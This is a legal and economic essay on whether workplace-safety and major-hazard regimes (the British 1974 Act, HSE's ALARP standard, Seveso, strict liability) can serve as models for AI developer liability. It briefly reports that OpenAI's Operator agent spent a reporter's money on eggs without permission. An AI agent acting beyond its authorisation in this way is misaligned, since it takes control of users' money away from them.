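# Major-hazard regimes and general safety duties as precedents for AI liability

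## The question, and the legal terms it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of developers make. Some of the harm these models do is ordinary, such as when a chatbot gives a customer false information or an agent spends money that nobody told it to spend. Experts inside and outside the companies also warn of far larger accidents, such as a computer worm that spreads worldwide. A legislature that wants to hold developers responsible has to decide which of these harms to cover. It can impose a duty that covers every foreseeable harm, or leave everyday harm to existing law and write special duties only for catastrophes.

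Lawmakers and courts have already made this choice for factories, chemical plants, explosives and nuclear reactors, and four of their answers now serve as models for AI. Since 1974, British law has placed a general duty on employers to keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty covers every risk their work creates and sets a goal without listing the measures needed to meet it. The European Union's Seveso rules are a major-hazard regime, which places extra requirements on the few sites that hold enough dangerous material to cause a very large accident. American courts impose strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, which stay highly dangerous even when people do them carefully. A firm that blasts rock therefore pays for the damage it causes, however careful it was. The US Price-Anderson Act requires nuclear operators to carry insurance, spreads the cost of a large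 accident across the industry and caps total liability.

### Acting before harm and paying after it

Regulation requires people to act before harm occurs. An inspector can order a factory to fit a guard on a machine, and a court can fine the factory for refusing, even if no worker has been hurt. Under liability, a worwho loses a finger can sue the factory afterward, and the prospect of paying damages should make the owner consider fitting a guard without being ordered to. The British duty and the Seveso rules are regulation. Strict liability for ultrahazardous activities fully fits this description of liability, while the Price-Anderson Act mostly arranges how victims are compensated.

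A fine goes to the state, so a developer can pay a heavy one for breaking a safety rule without paying its victims anything. Damages go to the victims, but they are paid too late to prevent the accident.

A safety statute can change who wins a lawsuit even if it doesn't mention compensation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness, while compliance usually does not protect a company from a suit.

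### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose a bakery's delivery van knocks down a cyclist. Under negligence, the bakery pays only if its driver failed to take reasonable care, for instance by speeding. Under strict liability, the bakery pays because its van caused the injury, even if the driver took reasonable care. Negligence is the usual rule, and the law mostly reserves strict liability for especially dangerous activities.

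In the simplest case, strict liability makes people no more careful than negligence does. Suppose a fast trip carries a 1 in 100 chance of a $10,000 accident, an expected loss of $100. Driving slowly costs the bakery $30 in wages and halves the risk, which cuts the expected loss to $50. The slow trip is better for society because it costs $80 in total, compared with $100 for the fast one. Under strict liability the bakery bears those totals itself, so it drives slowly. Under negligence, with slow driving as the standard of reasonable care, it also drives slowly, because it then spends $30 and owes nothing, while if it drove fast it would expect to pay $100.

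In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives the general form. If *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending and *h* the harm, the best level of care is the one that minimises *x + p(x)h*. Strict liability and negligence both lead the injurer to take this level of care, provided that courts set the standard correctly and the injurer can pay. Under strict liability a court needs only to measure the harm, whereas under negligence it must also work out how much care was right and how much the defendant took.

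The two rules differ in how many trips they lead the bakery to make. Economists call this the activity level, meaning how much of something people do, and distinguish it from the care level, meaning how carefully they do it. Suppose a delivery is worth $50 to the bakery. A slow trip costs society $80, made up of $30 in wages and $50 in expected harm that remains after all reasonable care, so the delivery should not happen. Under strict liability the bakery would bear the whole $80, so it does not send the van. Under negligence the careful bakery pays only the $30 in wages, so it does. The larger the remaining expected harm, the more excess activity negligence permits. This is the main economic argument for applying strict liability to activities that care cannot make safe.

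For an AI developer, care would include testing a model and building safeguards against misuse, while activity would include how many powerful models it trains and how widely it releases them. The same weakness affects anything else that a court would struggle to write into a standard of care. Shavell (2008) gives research and development as an example in *Liability for Accidents*. A court could check whether a company ran a customary safety test much more easily than it could decide whether the company should have spent twice as much on inventing a better one.

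One questionable assumption in this argument is that only the injurer can reduce the risk. Cyclists also choose how far to ride, and Shavell showed that no ordinary liability rule leads both sides to choose the right level of activity. Strict liability does better when the injurer's activity matters more than the victim's, which is probably true of a large AI accident because bystanders could do little to avoid it.

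The other assumption, that the injurer collects all the benefits of its activity, fits frontier AI badly. Ramakrishnan objects in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that much of the good a model does goes to people who never pay the developer. A company that bears all of the harm but receives only part of the benefit may release too little. This objection is strong for a model that finds software flaws so that others can repair them, but weak when the developer can charge for most of a model's benefits.

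### When to regulate and when to rely on liability

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) offers four grounds for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Differences in knowledge tend to favour liability over regulation, because a company usually knows better than an official what a precaution would cost and what it would achieve. Strict liability leaves the company to weigh the two itself. A badly informed regulator will order the wrong precautions, and a court deciding a negligence case can make the same mistake. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect wide gaps in information and technical skill between AI companies and their regulators, which on its face favours liability.

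But the argument assumes that the company looks for the risk. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating new dangers and disclosing what they find, since the results could help a future plaintiff. Society depends on these companies to discover the dangers. This seems to me the most serious difficulty in applying the knowledge argument to frontier AI, and a reason for rules that require testing and disclosure regardless of the law of damages.

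By contrast, limits on an injurer's ability to pay favor safety rules over liability. Lawyers call an injurer that could not cover the damages "judgment-proof". Damages beyond what it can pay give it no further reason to take care. A safety rule does not have this limit, because the cost of complying does not grow with the size of the accident.

The low chance of a suit also favours regulation for many AI harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, or whose system it was. In principle, a court could make up for the missing suits by raising damages. If only one injurer in four has to pay, Shavell's formula sets damages at four times the harm. For a large accident, though, higher damages only make it more likely that the company cannot pay them.

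Running costs do not clearly favor either liability or regulation. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on expenses such as lawyers and litigants' time for every dollar a victim receives. But it incurs those costs only after an accident, while a regulator needs staff every year, so liability saves the most when accidents are rare. For a catastrophe, that saving matters little because a regulator's budget is small compared with the loss it might prevent.

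Shavell concluded that societies broadly make the right choice between liability and regulation, leaving the typical accident to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he added that neither is necessarily better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack information and injurers sometimes escape paying for the harm they cause.

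Frontier AI is a difficult case because one company can cause accidents of every size. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, collected several small ones. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Liability worked because the passenger knew whom to blame and the airline could pay. In 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. Hardly anyone would go to court over that sum, even if the same fault cost a million people $31 each. The case for regulation therefore covers harms too small to be worth a lawsuit, as well as catastrophes whose damages exceed the company's assets.

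### What developers face today

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of accident liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. It already covers a wide range of foreseeable injury to people and property. A new general duty would therefore do less to widen the range of harms covered than to add a regulator able to act before anyone gets hurt.

Negligence law has gaps. It compensates purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a consumer defrauded by a badly made AI sales agent might recover nothing from the developer. Plaintiffs must also prove that the developer was careless, even though they cannot see its work.

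Product liability, the law on defective goods, could ease that burden because parts of it do not depend on fault, but whether it applies to AI is unsettled. Haykel reports that American courts have typically classed standalone software as a service, and Ramakrishnan finds no state court that has clearly resolved the matter. Early cases may not decide the question. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Legislatures have made narrower changes. California, for example, has barred defendants from arguing that they owe nothing because an AI system acted autonomously.

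The EU has legislated that software is a product, in its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). A recital quoted in DataGuidance's *EU* counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one until it was corrected in May 2026.

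A claimant under the directive must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must presume a defect if the company withholds evidence that it has to disclose, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. They must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it.

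The directive has limits that matter for large accidents. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data not used purely for professional purposes. If a worm destroyed a hospital's servers, an injured patient might have a claim but the hospital would not. A developer also avoids liability if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could help companies whose models behave unexpectedly, though member states may remove it for particular kinds of product. But neither a contract nor national law may limit what the company owes the injured person, so member states cannot cap these claims.

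A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over carelessness. The Commission proposed it in September 2022. It would have lightened the burden of proof, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). In February 2025 the Commission signalled that it would drop the plan, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal that October. Each country's own law still governs claims outside the product directive, including the hospital's.

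### Five questions for comparing the models

The precedents differ in so many details that a comparison needs fixed points. Five questions supply them:

1. Whom does the rule cover?
2. What triggers it: carrying on the activity, crossing a threshold of size or danger, or causing harm?
3. What standard must the covered party meet?
4. Who pays, and up to what sum?
5. Who enforces the rule?

Ordinary negligence law applies to almost everyone. It requires reasonable care, and when carelessness causes harm, the victim can sue the careless party for damages that have no fixed limit. A legislature can change one of these features and keep the rest, sometimes with odd results. Strict liability with a low cap, for example, would make a careful developer pay in full for a moderate accident but excuse a reckless one from most of the cost of a catastrophe.

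## The general safety duty in British workplace law

Britain's general safety duty comes from the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which grew out of dissatisfaction with a system of detailed rules.

### Why the Robens committee preferred goals to rules

In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the nationalised coal industry, to review the law on safety at work. Work then killed about 1,000 people a year and injured half a million. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) reports that the committee found nine main groups of statutes, nearly 500 sets of regulations and, in England alone, seven separate inspectorates. Legislators had built up this law over a century by responding to one danger at a time, and it still left many workers uncovered. *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016) puts their number at 5 to 8 million.

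New rules also came slowly. A factory regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. Meanwhile, the chief inspector of factories warned in 1970 that industry could make materials with almost any property it wanted, on a scale that would have seemed unbelievable not long before. A general duty handles such change better than a list of specific rules, because an employer who must keep workers safe has to protect them from a new chemical on the day it arrives, even if no official has heard of it. The main attraction of a general duty for AI is likewise that it would cover new risks before regulators had written rules for them.

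The Robens committee supported the change by noting that in five out of six reported factory accidents, nobody had broken a specific rule. It inferred that rules about guards and ventilation missed much of what causes accidents, such as poor training and inattentive managers. I think the figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule that works prevents the accidents it is aimed at, so the accidents that still happen will mostly be of other kinds. But it shows that perfect enforcement of the existing rules would not have prevented most of the reported accidents.

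The committee's more controversial claim was that detailed law made employers and workers apathetic, because they came to see safety as the inspector's job. The inspectors could not do that job alone. In a 1973 House of Lords debate, recorded in Hansard's *Safety and health at work*, a speaker cited the chief inspector's remark that 638 inspectors were looking after 198,000 factories, or about 310 each. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, wanted more inspectors and higher fines, but according to Sirrs, whom Ashton quotes, the committee quickly dismissed this request. The Congress also told the committee that it opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care.

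Critics also disliked the chairman, Robens, who was running the National Coal Board in 1966 when one of its waste tips slid onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing 144 people. An official tribunal severely criticised him and the Board. The unions nevertheless accepted the Robens report as an improvement on the old law and joined employers in pressing for quick legislation.

The Act combines general duties with detailed rules. Its first section provides for regulations and approved codes of practice to replace the old statutes gradually, and many are now in force. Regulations ban some lead glazes in potteries and make hard hats compulsory on building sites. Others implement the EU's Seveso rules for sites that could cause a major accident. A country that copied only the general duty would therefore be copying only part of the British system.

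### How the sections work together

Suppose a bakery installs a large dough mixer. Section 2 requires the bakery to protect its employees, so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty expressly includes safe machinery and ways of working, safe handling of substances, training and supervision, and a safe building with safe exits. The bakery will have to guard the blades and train whoever cleans them. Unless it is very small, it must also put its safety policy in writing.

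Section 3 extends the duty to everyone else the business might endanger. Flour dust can explode, so the bakery owes a duty to its neighbours and to the electrician who comes to fix the lights. This section is the most relevant to AI, because it protects people who have no contract with the company. The courts have read it broadly. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), a contractor's employee suffered burns while repairing a tank at a chemical plant. The House of Lords upheld the plant owner's conviction, because having its tanks repaired was part of how it ran its business.

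Section 3 covers only risks to health and safety, so an AI agent wasting a customer's money on eggs would not be a breach. Since 2015, self-employed people have owed the duty only if their work is of a kind listed in regulations.

Section 6 covers the company that made the mixer. Anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe to use, clean and maintain. They must arrange testing and tell buyers what they need to know to use it safely, including any serious risk that comes to light later. Designers and manufacturers must also carry out any research needed to discover and reduce the risks. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI developers from looking for dangers, but under section 6 a manufacturer breaks the law by failing to look. However, the Act defines an article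 as plant or a component of plant, which fits a mixer much better than software.

Section 33 makes it a crime to breach any of these duties, even if no one is injured. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the trustees of the Science Museum in London, whose poorly maintained cooling system could have released the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. The prosecution did not have to show that any passer-by had inhaled the bacteria. A Crown Court can impose an unlimited fine and imprison an individual for up to two years. Directors also commit an offence if the company broke the law with their consent or through their neglect.

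Most enforcement does not involve prosecution. An inspector from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, or from a local authority can serve an improvement notice, which gives the bakery a deadline to fix the mixer. If the inspector believes there is a risk of serious injury, they can serve a prohibition notice to stop the bakery from using the mixer immediately. Ignoring either notice is an offence under section 33.

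Section 40 makes the duty much easier to enforce. Once the prosecution shows that the bakery exposed people to a real risk, the bakery must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Chargot* (2008) the House of Lords confirmed that prosecutors need not identify exactly what the employer should have done differently. The accused in a criminal case seldom has to prove anything, but the exception makes sense here because the company has the records and knows what the alternatives would have cost.

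Section 47 prevents anyone from suing for breach of the general duties, so a baker who loses a finger in a mixer has to bring an ordinary negligence claim. The employer's conviction would help that claim because English civil courts accept it as evidence. Until 2013, injured workers could also sue for breach of many of the detailed regulations, some of which made employers pay even when they had taken every reasonable precaution. Parliament removed that right in most cases after HSE assessed the effects of the change in *Strict Liability in Health and Safety at Work Legislation* (2012). British law thus separates the safety duty from compensation more sharply than American law does.

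The Act also does not ensure that the bakery can pay damages. A separate 1969 statute requires most employers to carry at least £5 million of insurance against claims by their own workers. It does not require insurance for harm to the public, which is the main kind of harm a large AI accident would cause.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

The phrase "reasonably practicable" is older than the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and its accepted meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A coal miner had died in a rock fall on an underground road, and his widow sued. The law required the Board to make its roads secure unless it could prove that doing so was not reasonably practicable. The Board failed to prove this, and the widow won.

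Lord Justice Asquith explained the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner should have done this weighing before the accident.

So a precaution can cost more than it is worth and still be compulsory. *ALARP "at a glance"* gives HSE staff two easy cases. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same standard.) Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

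The legal basis for the word "gross" is weaker than HSE's confidence suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim from before the Act, whereas breach of the Act is a crime. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), the House of Lords considered the same phrase without using "gross" or "grossly". A contributor to the safety professionals' forum thread *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949* adds that the difference between disproportion and gross disproportion rarely comes up, because most employers follow industry practice.

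HSE works in much the same way. Its inspectors usually ask whether the employer follows "good practice" rather than making a calculation. Good practice means measures that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law after discussion with employers, unions and others. An employer that wants to use other measures must show that they work at least as well. This makes a vague duty fairly predictable for a bakery, because bakeries have fitted guards to mixers for a long time.

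When a new technology has no good practice of its own, HSE expects the company to apply whatever existing practice fits, ask what more it could do, and do it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE also warns its inspectors against treating a high standard as compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it. This warning is sensible when thousands of firms run similar machines, but it would cause problems in frontier AI, where a few companies are most of the industry and the strictest of them may be the only evidence of what is practicable.

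### Putting a number on the duty

Where a hazard is large or new, HSE may expect a cost-benefit analysis. It starts with how much risk is tolerable at all. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, gives these guidelines:

| Risk | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of death below about 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |
| Yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Unacceptable, with rare exceptions |
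| Yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable |
| One accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people, with a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable |

A company may run a risk that falls between the acceptable and unacceptable levels if it has reduced that risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It must reduce any risk above the upper limits almost regardless of cost.

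The limit for large accidents exists because limits on individual risk can miss them. A plant might have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 100 of its 10,000 neighbours. Each neighbour's own risk would be only one in a million a year, which HSE would call broadly acceptable, even though the town faces a possible disaster. HSE based the 50-death figure on the cluster of fuel and chemical sites on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The figure therefore reflects a political decision about one industrial area, and HSE cautions that it may not suit other kinds of hazard.

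Now suppose that this plant will run for 20 years. The expected number of deaths is

1/10,000 × 100 × 20 = 0.2.

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, removing the risk is worth £400,000. HSE multiplies this benefit by a disproportion factor, which is how many times larger than the benefit the cost can be before it counts as grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 10, the operator must adopt a measure that eliminates the risk unless it costs more than about £4 million. If the measure only halves the risk, the limit is about £2 million.

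The £2 million figure is slightly low. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently puts a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, which raises the limit to about £4.5 million. Of that £2,264,000, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output. These values measure what people would pay for small reductions in risk. When HSE used a figure of £1 million, it explained that an average person would pay about £10 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000.

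The factor of 10 is a rule of thumb. HSE has no formula for it and reports that the courts have given no authoritative guidance. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE gave to a public inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The plant's risk counts as high. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn document on the British version of the Seveso rules, extended the 50-death limit to other sizes of accident by halving the permitted frequency whenever the number of deaths doubles. That puts the limit for 100 deaths at 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the plant's current risk. In principle, the operator could no longer rely on a cost-benefit calculation if the plant were any riskier, but under the same guidance, inspectors were not to enforce reductions when the only objection was the number of people who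 might die together.

A factor of 10 also requires much more care than an economist would recommend. By Shavell's formula, the operator should spend at most £400,000 to remove this risk. The other £3.6 million might save more lives elsewhere. HSE defends the bias as erring on the side of safety. I think some bias is reasonable when nobody can be sure that the chance is 1 in 10,000, but it is much harder to say whether it should be tenfold.

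An operator's inability to pay doesn't reduce its duty, because HSE ignores ability to pay when it assesses what a measure costs. HSE also limits what counts as a cost. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft HSE document published by the pipeline operators' association, lets a company count production that it loses permanently. If the company only delays production, it can count little more than the interest. Any savings from the measure are deducted from its cost.

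### Who knows the probability?

An example in the same draft shows how much the required spending depends on the estimated chance of an accident. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 240, and analysts put its chance at 1 in 100,000 a year. Eliminating the risk over 25 years is worth £8,200, so even with a factor of 10 the company need spend only about £82,000. If the true chance were 100 times higher, the figure would be £8.2 million.

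For the plant that could kill 100 people, the limit moves in the same way:

| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected deaths over 20 years | Required spending, with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | up to £40 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | up to £4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | up to £400,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 | up to £40,000 |

The range is wider than this. In the top row the risk is intolerable, so £40 million would not be the limit. In the bottom row HSE would probably accept a smaller factor, and with a factor of 2 the limit is £8,000.

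A chemical company can estimate such probabilities from records of how often valves and pumps fail. The estimates will still be uncertain, so HSE expects the company to test how the result changes with different assumptions. Suppose a safety system for the 100-death plant costs £6 million, which is 15 times the benefit and looks grossly disproportionate. If the accident could easily be three times as likely as the company assumed, the limit would be £12 million, and the company would not have shown that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

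Where there are no records to start from, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* calls for precaution if there is good reason to think that serious harm could occur but nobody can confidently estimate how likely it is. A sound theory of how the harm would come about is reason enough, even if the harm has never happened. HSE then builds "credible scenarios", which range from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one, and regulates as if the chosen scenario were real. For example, it might assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as proof of safety, although it gives some weight to a long and thorough search that finds nothing.

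This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but people would still disagree about which scenario to use, and that choice largely determines how much the company must spend. For frontier AI, the developer and a worried scientist would choose different scenarios, and neither would have a failure record to support their choice. HSE's limit for large accidents doesn't solve this problem. Extended to a million deaths, it would allow a chance of 1 in 100 million a year, and I don't see how anyone could demonstrate that a frontier model meets that limit.

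Section 40 partly addresses this problem, because a developer that could not justify its estimate would struggle to prove in court that it had done enough. But the section helps only once someone has brought a case. An inspector who wants to stop an activity needs grounds for believing that it is dangerous, which requires some of the company's knowledge.

### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission thought the British standard was too weak. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect of their work, without the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". It lets countries excuse employers for certain events that were unforeseeable or that all due care could not have prevented, but does not mention precautions that cost too much. In March 2005 the Commission took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice in case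 C-127/05. It claimed that British law gave employers an escape clause, according to Agence Europe's *Court accepts "reasonably practicable" qualification in British legislation* (2007).

The British government replied that its courts interpreted the phrase strictly enough to achieve the directive's aims. As HSE described the case, some other member states wrote their duties in absolute terms but let judges apply them flexibly, so the difference was partly in the drafting. The government also pointed to Britain's safety record, which was among the best in Europe.

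The Commission lost in June 2007 for two reasons. First, according to the case note *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, the Court held that the directive states a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability. The directive therefore does not require no-fault liability, and Britain could excuse an employer that had done everything reasonably practicable. Second, the Commission argued that the qualification also reduced what employers had to do, but failed to show how. McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, attributes the defeat to the lack of a sufficiently clear argument backed by evidence.

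The judgment therefore supports the British standard less than it appears to. The Court did not hold that weighing lives against money is always compatible with the directive. McDonald thought the Advocate General's opinion in the case might keep the question open.

### Have workplace deaths fallen because of the Act?

Work-related accidents killed 126 workers in Great Britain in the year to March 2026, according to HSE (2026). That is provisionally the lowest total on record outside the pandemic years. There were 217 deaths in 2005/06 and 495 in 1981. HSM's *Lesson in safety* (2022) credits the Act with cutting deaths to around a tenth of the 1,000 or more a year in the early 1970s.

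The Act does not deserve all the credit for the fall in workplace deaths. The early figures are not strictly comparable with later ones, because employers reported only the deaths of employees before 1981, and the Robens committee had doubts about the numbers it used. Britain has also lost much of its most dangerous work. Ashton notes that whole industries that gave evidence to the committee have gone. Farming, forestry and fishing still kill 8.09 of every 100,000 workers a year, compared with 0.37 across all industries. If 100,000 people left those industries for jobs of average risk, there would be nearly eight fewer deaths a year without any job becoming safer.

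Machines and emergency medicine have also improved since 1974, and Britain has adopted many detailed safety regulations, some to implement EU directives. We can't observe what would have happened under the old statutes. HSE's latest comparison with 35 other countries supports the view that Britain is one of the safest places to work, but it relies on statistical models and does not isolate the effect of the law. I would guess that the Act helped, because its general duty at least brought millions of previously uncovered workers under the law, but the fatality figures can't show how much it helped.

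They also leave out the 104 people who were not at work but died in work-related accidents in 2025/26, and deaths from diseases such as mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Mesothelioma killed 2,146 people in 2024, about 17 times the number of workers who died in accidents the following year. Many of them breathed in asbestos dust before the 1980s, so their deaths are weak evidence of how well the Act works today, but they show how long a dangerous practice can continue before its victims appear in any statistics.

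The more serious gap for frontier AI concerns rare disasters. Falls from a height caused 31 of the 126 deaths, and a country can steadily reduce falls while the risk of an explosion at a chemical site grows. The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot killed nobody, so it does not appear in the annual count of deaths.

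## General duties proposed for AI developers

The general duty reached digital technology through social media. In 2018 Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former official who had helped set up the communications regulator Ofcom, began arguing that social networks should have a statutory duty of care. The charity Carnegie UK published their full proposal, *Online harm reduction*, in April 2019. Woods and Perrin drew on the Health and Safety at Work Act and on the law that makes occupiers keep their premises reasonably safe for visitors. They reasoned that a social network is also a place that a company designs and controls.

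A social network's recommendation system might show a teenager ever more extreme dieting videos. Each video may be lawful, so a rule against unlawful posts would not help. Under the Carnegie proposal, the company would have to find out what its recommendations do to teenagers and take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A regulator would enforce the duty, and Parliament would not have to list every kind of harmful post.

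The government adopted the idea in a white paper the same month, but the Online Safety Act 2023 has separate duties for illegal content and for content harmful to children, with lists of offences and harms attached, instead of a single general duty. In November 2022 ministers dropped the planned duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults, which critics had attacked as a threat to free speech. One open-ended duty survived, which requires services that children are likely to use to deal also with kinds of content that the Act does not name, if these create a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children.

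Parliament also set a softer standard in the Online Safety Act than in British workplace safety law, which requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Act requires "proportionate" measures, and what is proportionate depends partly on the company's size and capacity. A company that adopts the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice is treated as complying. This makes the law predictable, but it gives a company little legal reason to act on a known danger that the codes don't cover.

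AI chatbots soon exposed a weakness in listing the services covered. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act applies to a chatbot if users can share its output with one another or if it searches several websites. As passed in 2023, the Act largely missed chatbots that only talk privately with one person, although these could encourage a teenager to starve herself just as a social network could.

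### What British employers who use AI must already do

The 1974 Act sets goals, so it applies whatever technology an employer uses, and HSE says this includes AI. An employer that uses an AI system to direct forklift trucks in a warehouse must assess the risk to the people working there and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE expects the assessment to cover cyber security, because a hacker who took control of a forklift could injure someone.

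The Act is harder to apply to the AI's developer. HSE says it regulates AI in the workplaces it oversees and in machinery and other products made for work, so its remit includes the company that built the forklift. A company that trained a general-purpose model and sold it to the forklift maker is further removed from the workplace, and section 6 of the Act also fits software poorly. Section 3, which protects the public, might in principle cover a British developer whose model endangered strangers, but HSE does not claim that role in its statement. Most frontier developers also train their models outside Great Britain.

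Even for employers, HSE has not finished working out what the duty requires. In the version of its statement dated December 2025, HSE promised only to keep developing its approach. The newer version adds plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI. HSE is also studying whether people in major-hazard industries perform worse when they leave their thinking to a machine.

### Three American proposals

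No major proposal for AI developers appears to name the 1974 Act as its model. The nearest equivalents are American and come from product liability law. They cover harm of any size, as the British duty does, but rely mainly on lawsuits for enforcement.

The most complete proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. A developer would have to pay for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care in designing an AI system or in giving instructions and warnings. It would also have to pay if the system did not perform as expressly promised, or if a defect made the system unreasonably dangerous. It would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken "all possible care". In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), a statement from Hawley's office, he compared AI to a toy car.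 Parents can sue the maker of a defective toy that injures their child, and he wants the same rule for AI.

The bill defines harm to include not only physical injury and property damage but also financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, for which people often can't get compensation under ordinary negligence law. It would cover the reporter whose AI agent bought eggs without permission, and a state attorney general could claim damages on behalf of everyone who had lost a similar sum.

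The bill is less clear about whether companies could sue. Its definition of a claimant includes them, and one heading refers to "harm to business", but the section that creates the right to sue lists only the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. If a worm destroyed a hospital's servers, the hospital might have no claim under the bill, just as it would have none under the EU's product directive.

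If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the court can make the business that deployed its system pay instead. This helps victims of a small developer, but it would help less after a catastrophe, when the deployer might not be able to pay either.

The bill would let a court order a developer to stop what it was doing and let the US Attorney General seek civil penalties, but only after a dangerous model had hurt someone, because every ground of developer liability requires harm. British prosecutors can act before any harm occurs, as the Science Museum case showed.

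Durbin introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). A year later, Hawley was still calling for product-liability standards (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, and Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

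The second proposal is the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released on 18 March 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), describes liability provisions very close to those of the AI LEAD Act. Injured people could sue for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty, and the list of harms is similarly wide.

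Blackburn's draft goes further by combining a general rule on compensation with a role for regulators. It puts a duty of care on chatbot companies and treats a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice under federal consumer law, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. Developers of advanced AI that refused to take part in federal evaluations of their models could face fines of at least $1 million a day.

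Two days after the release, Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft. The Fulcrum contrasts it with a rival "light-touch" federal framework, under which Congress would avoid open-ended liability and developers would not be held responsible for other people's misuse of their tools. The limit on responsibility for misuse would matter a great deal, because many of the feared AI accidents begin with a user who means harm.

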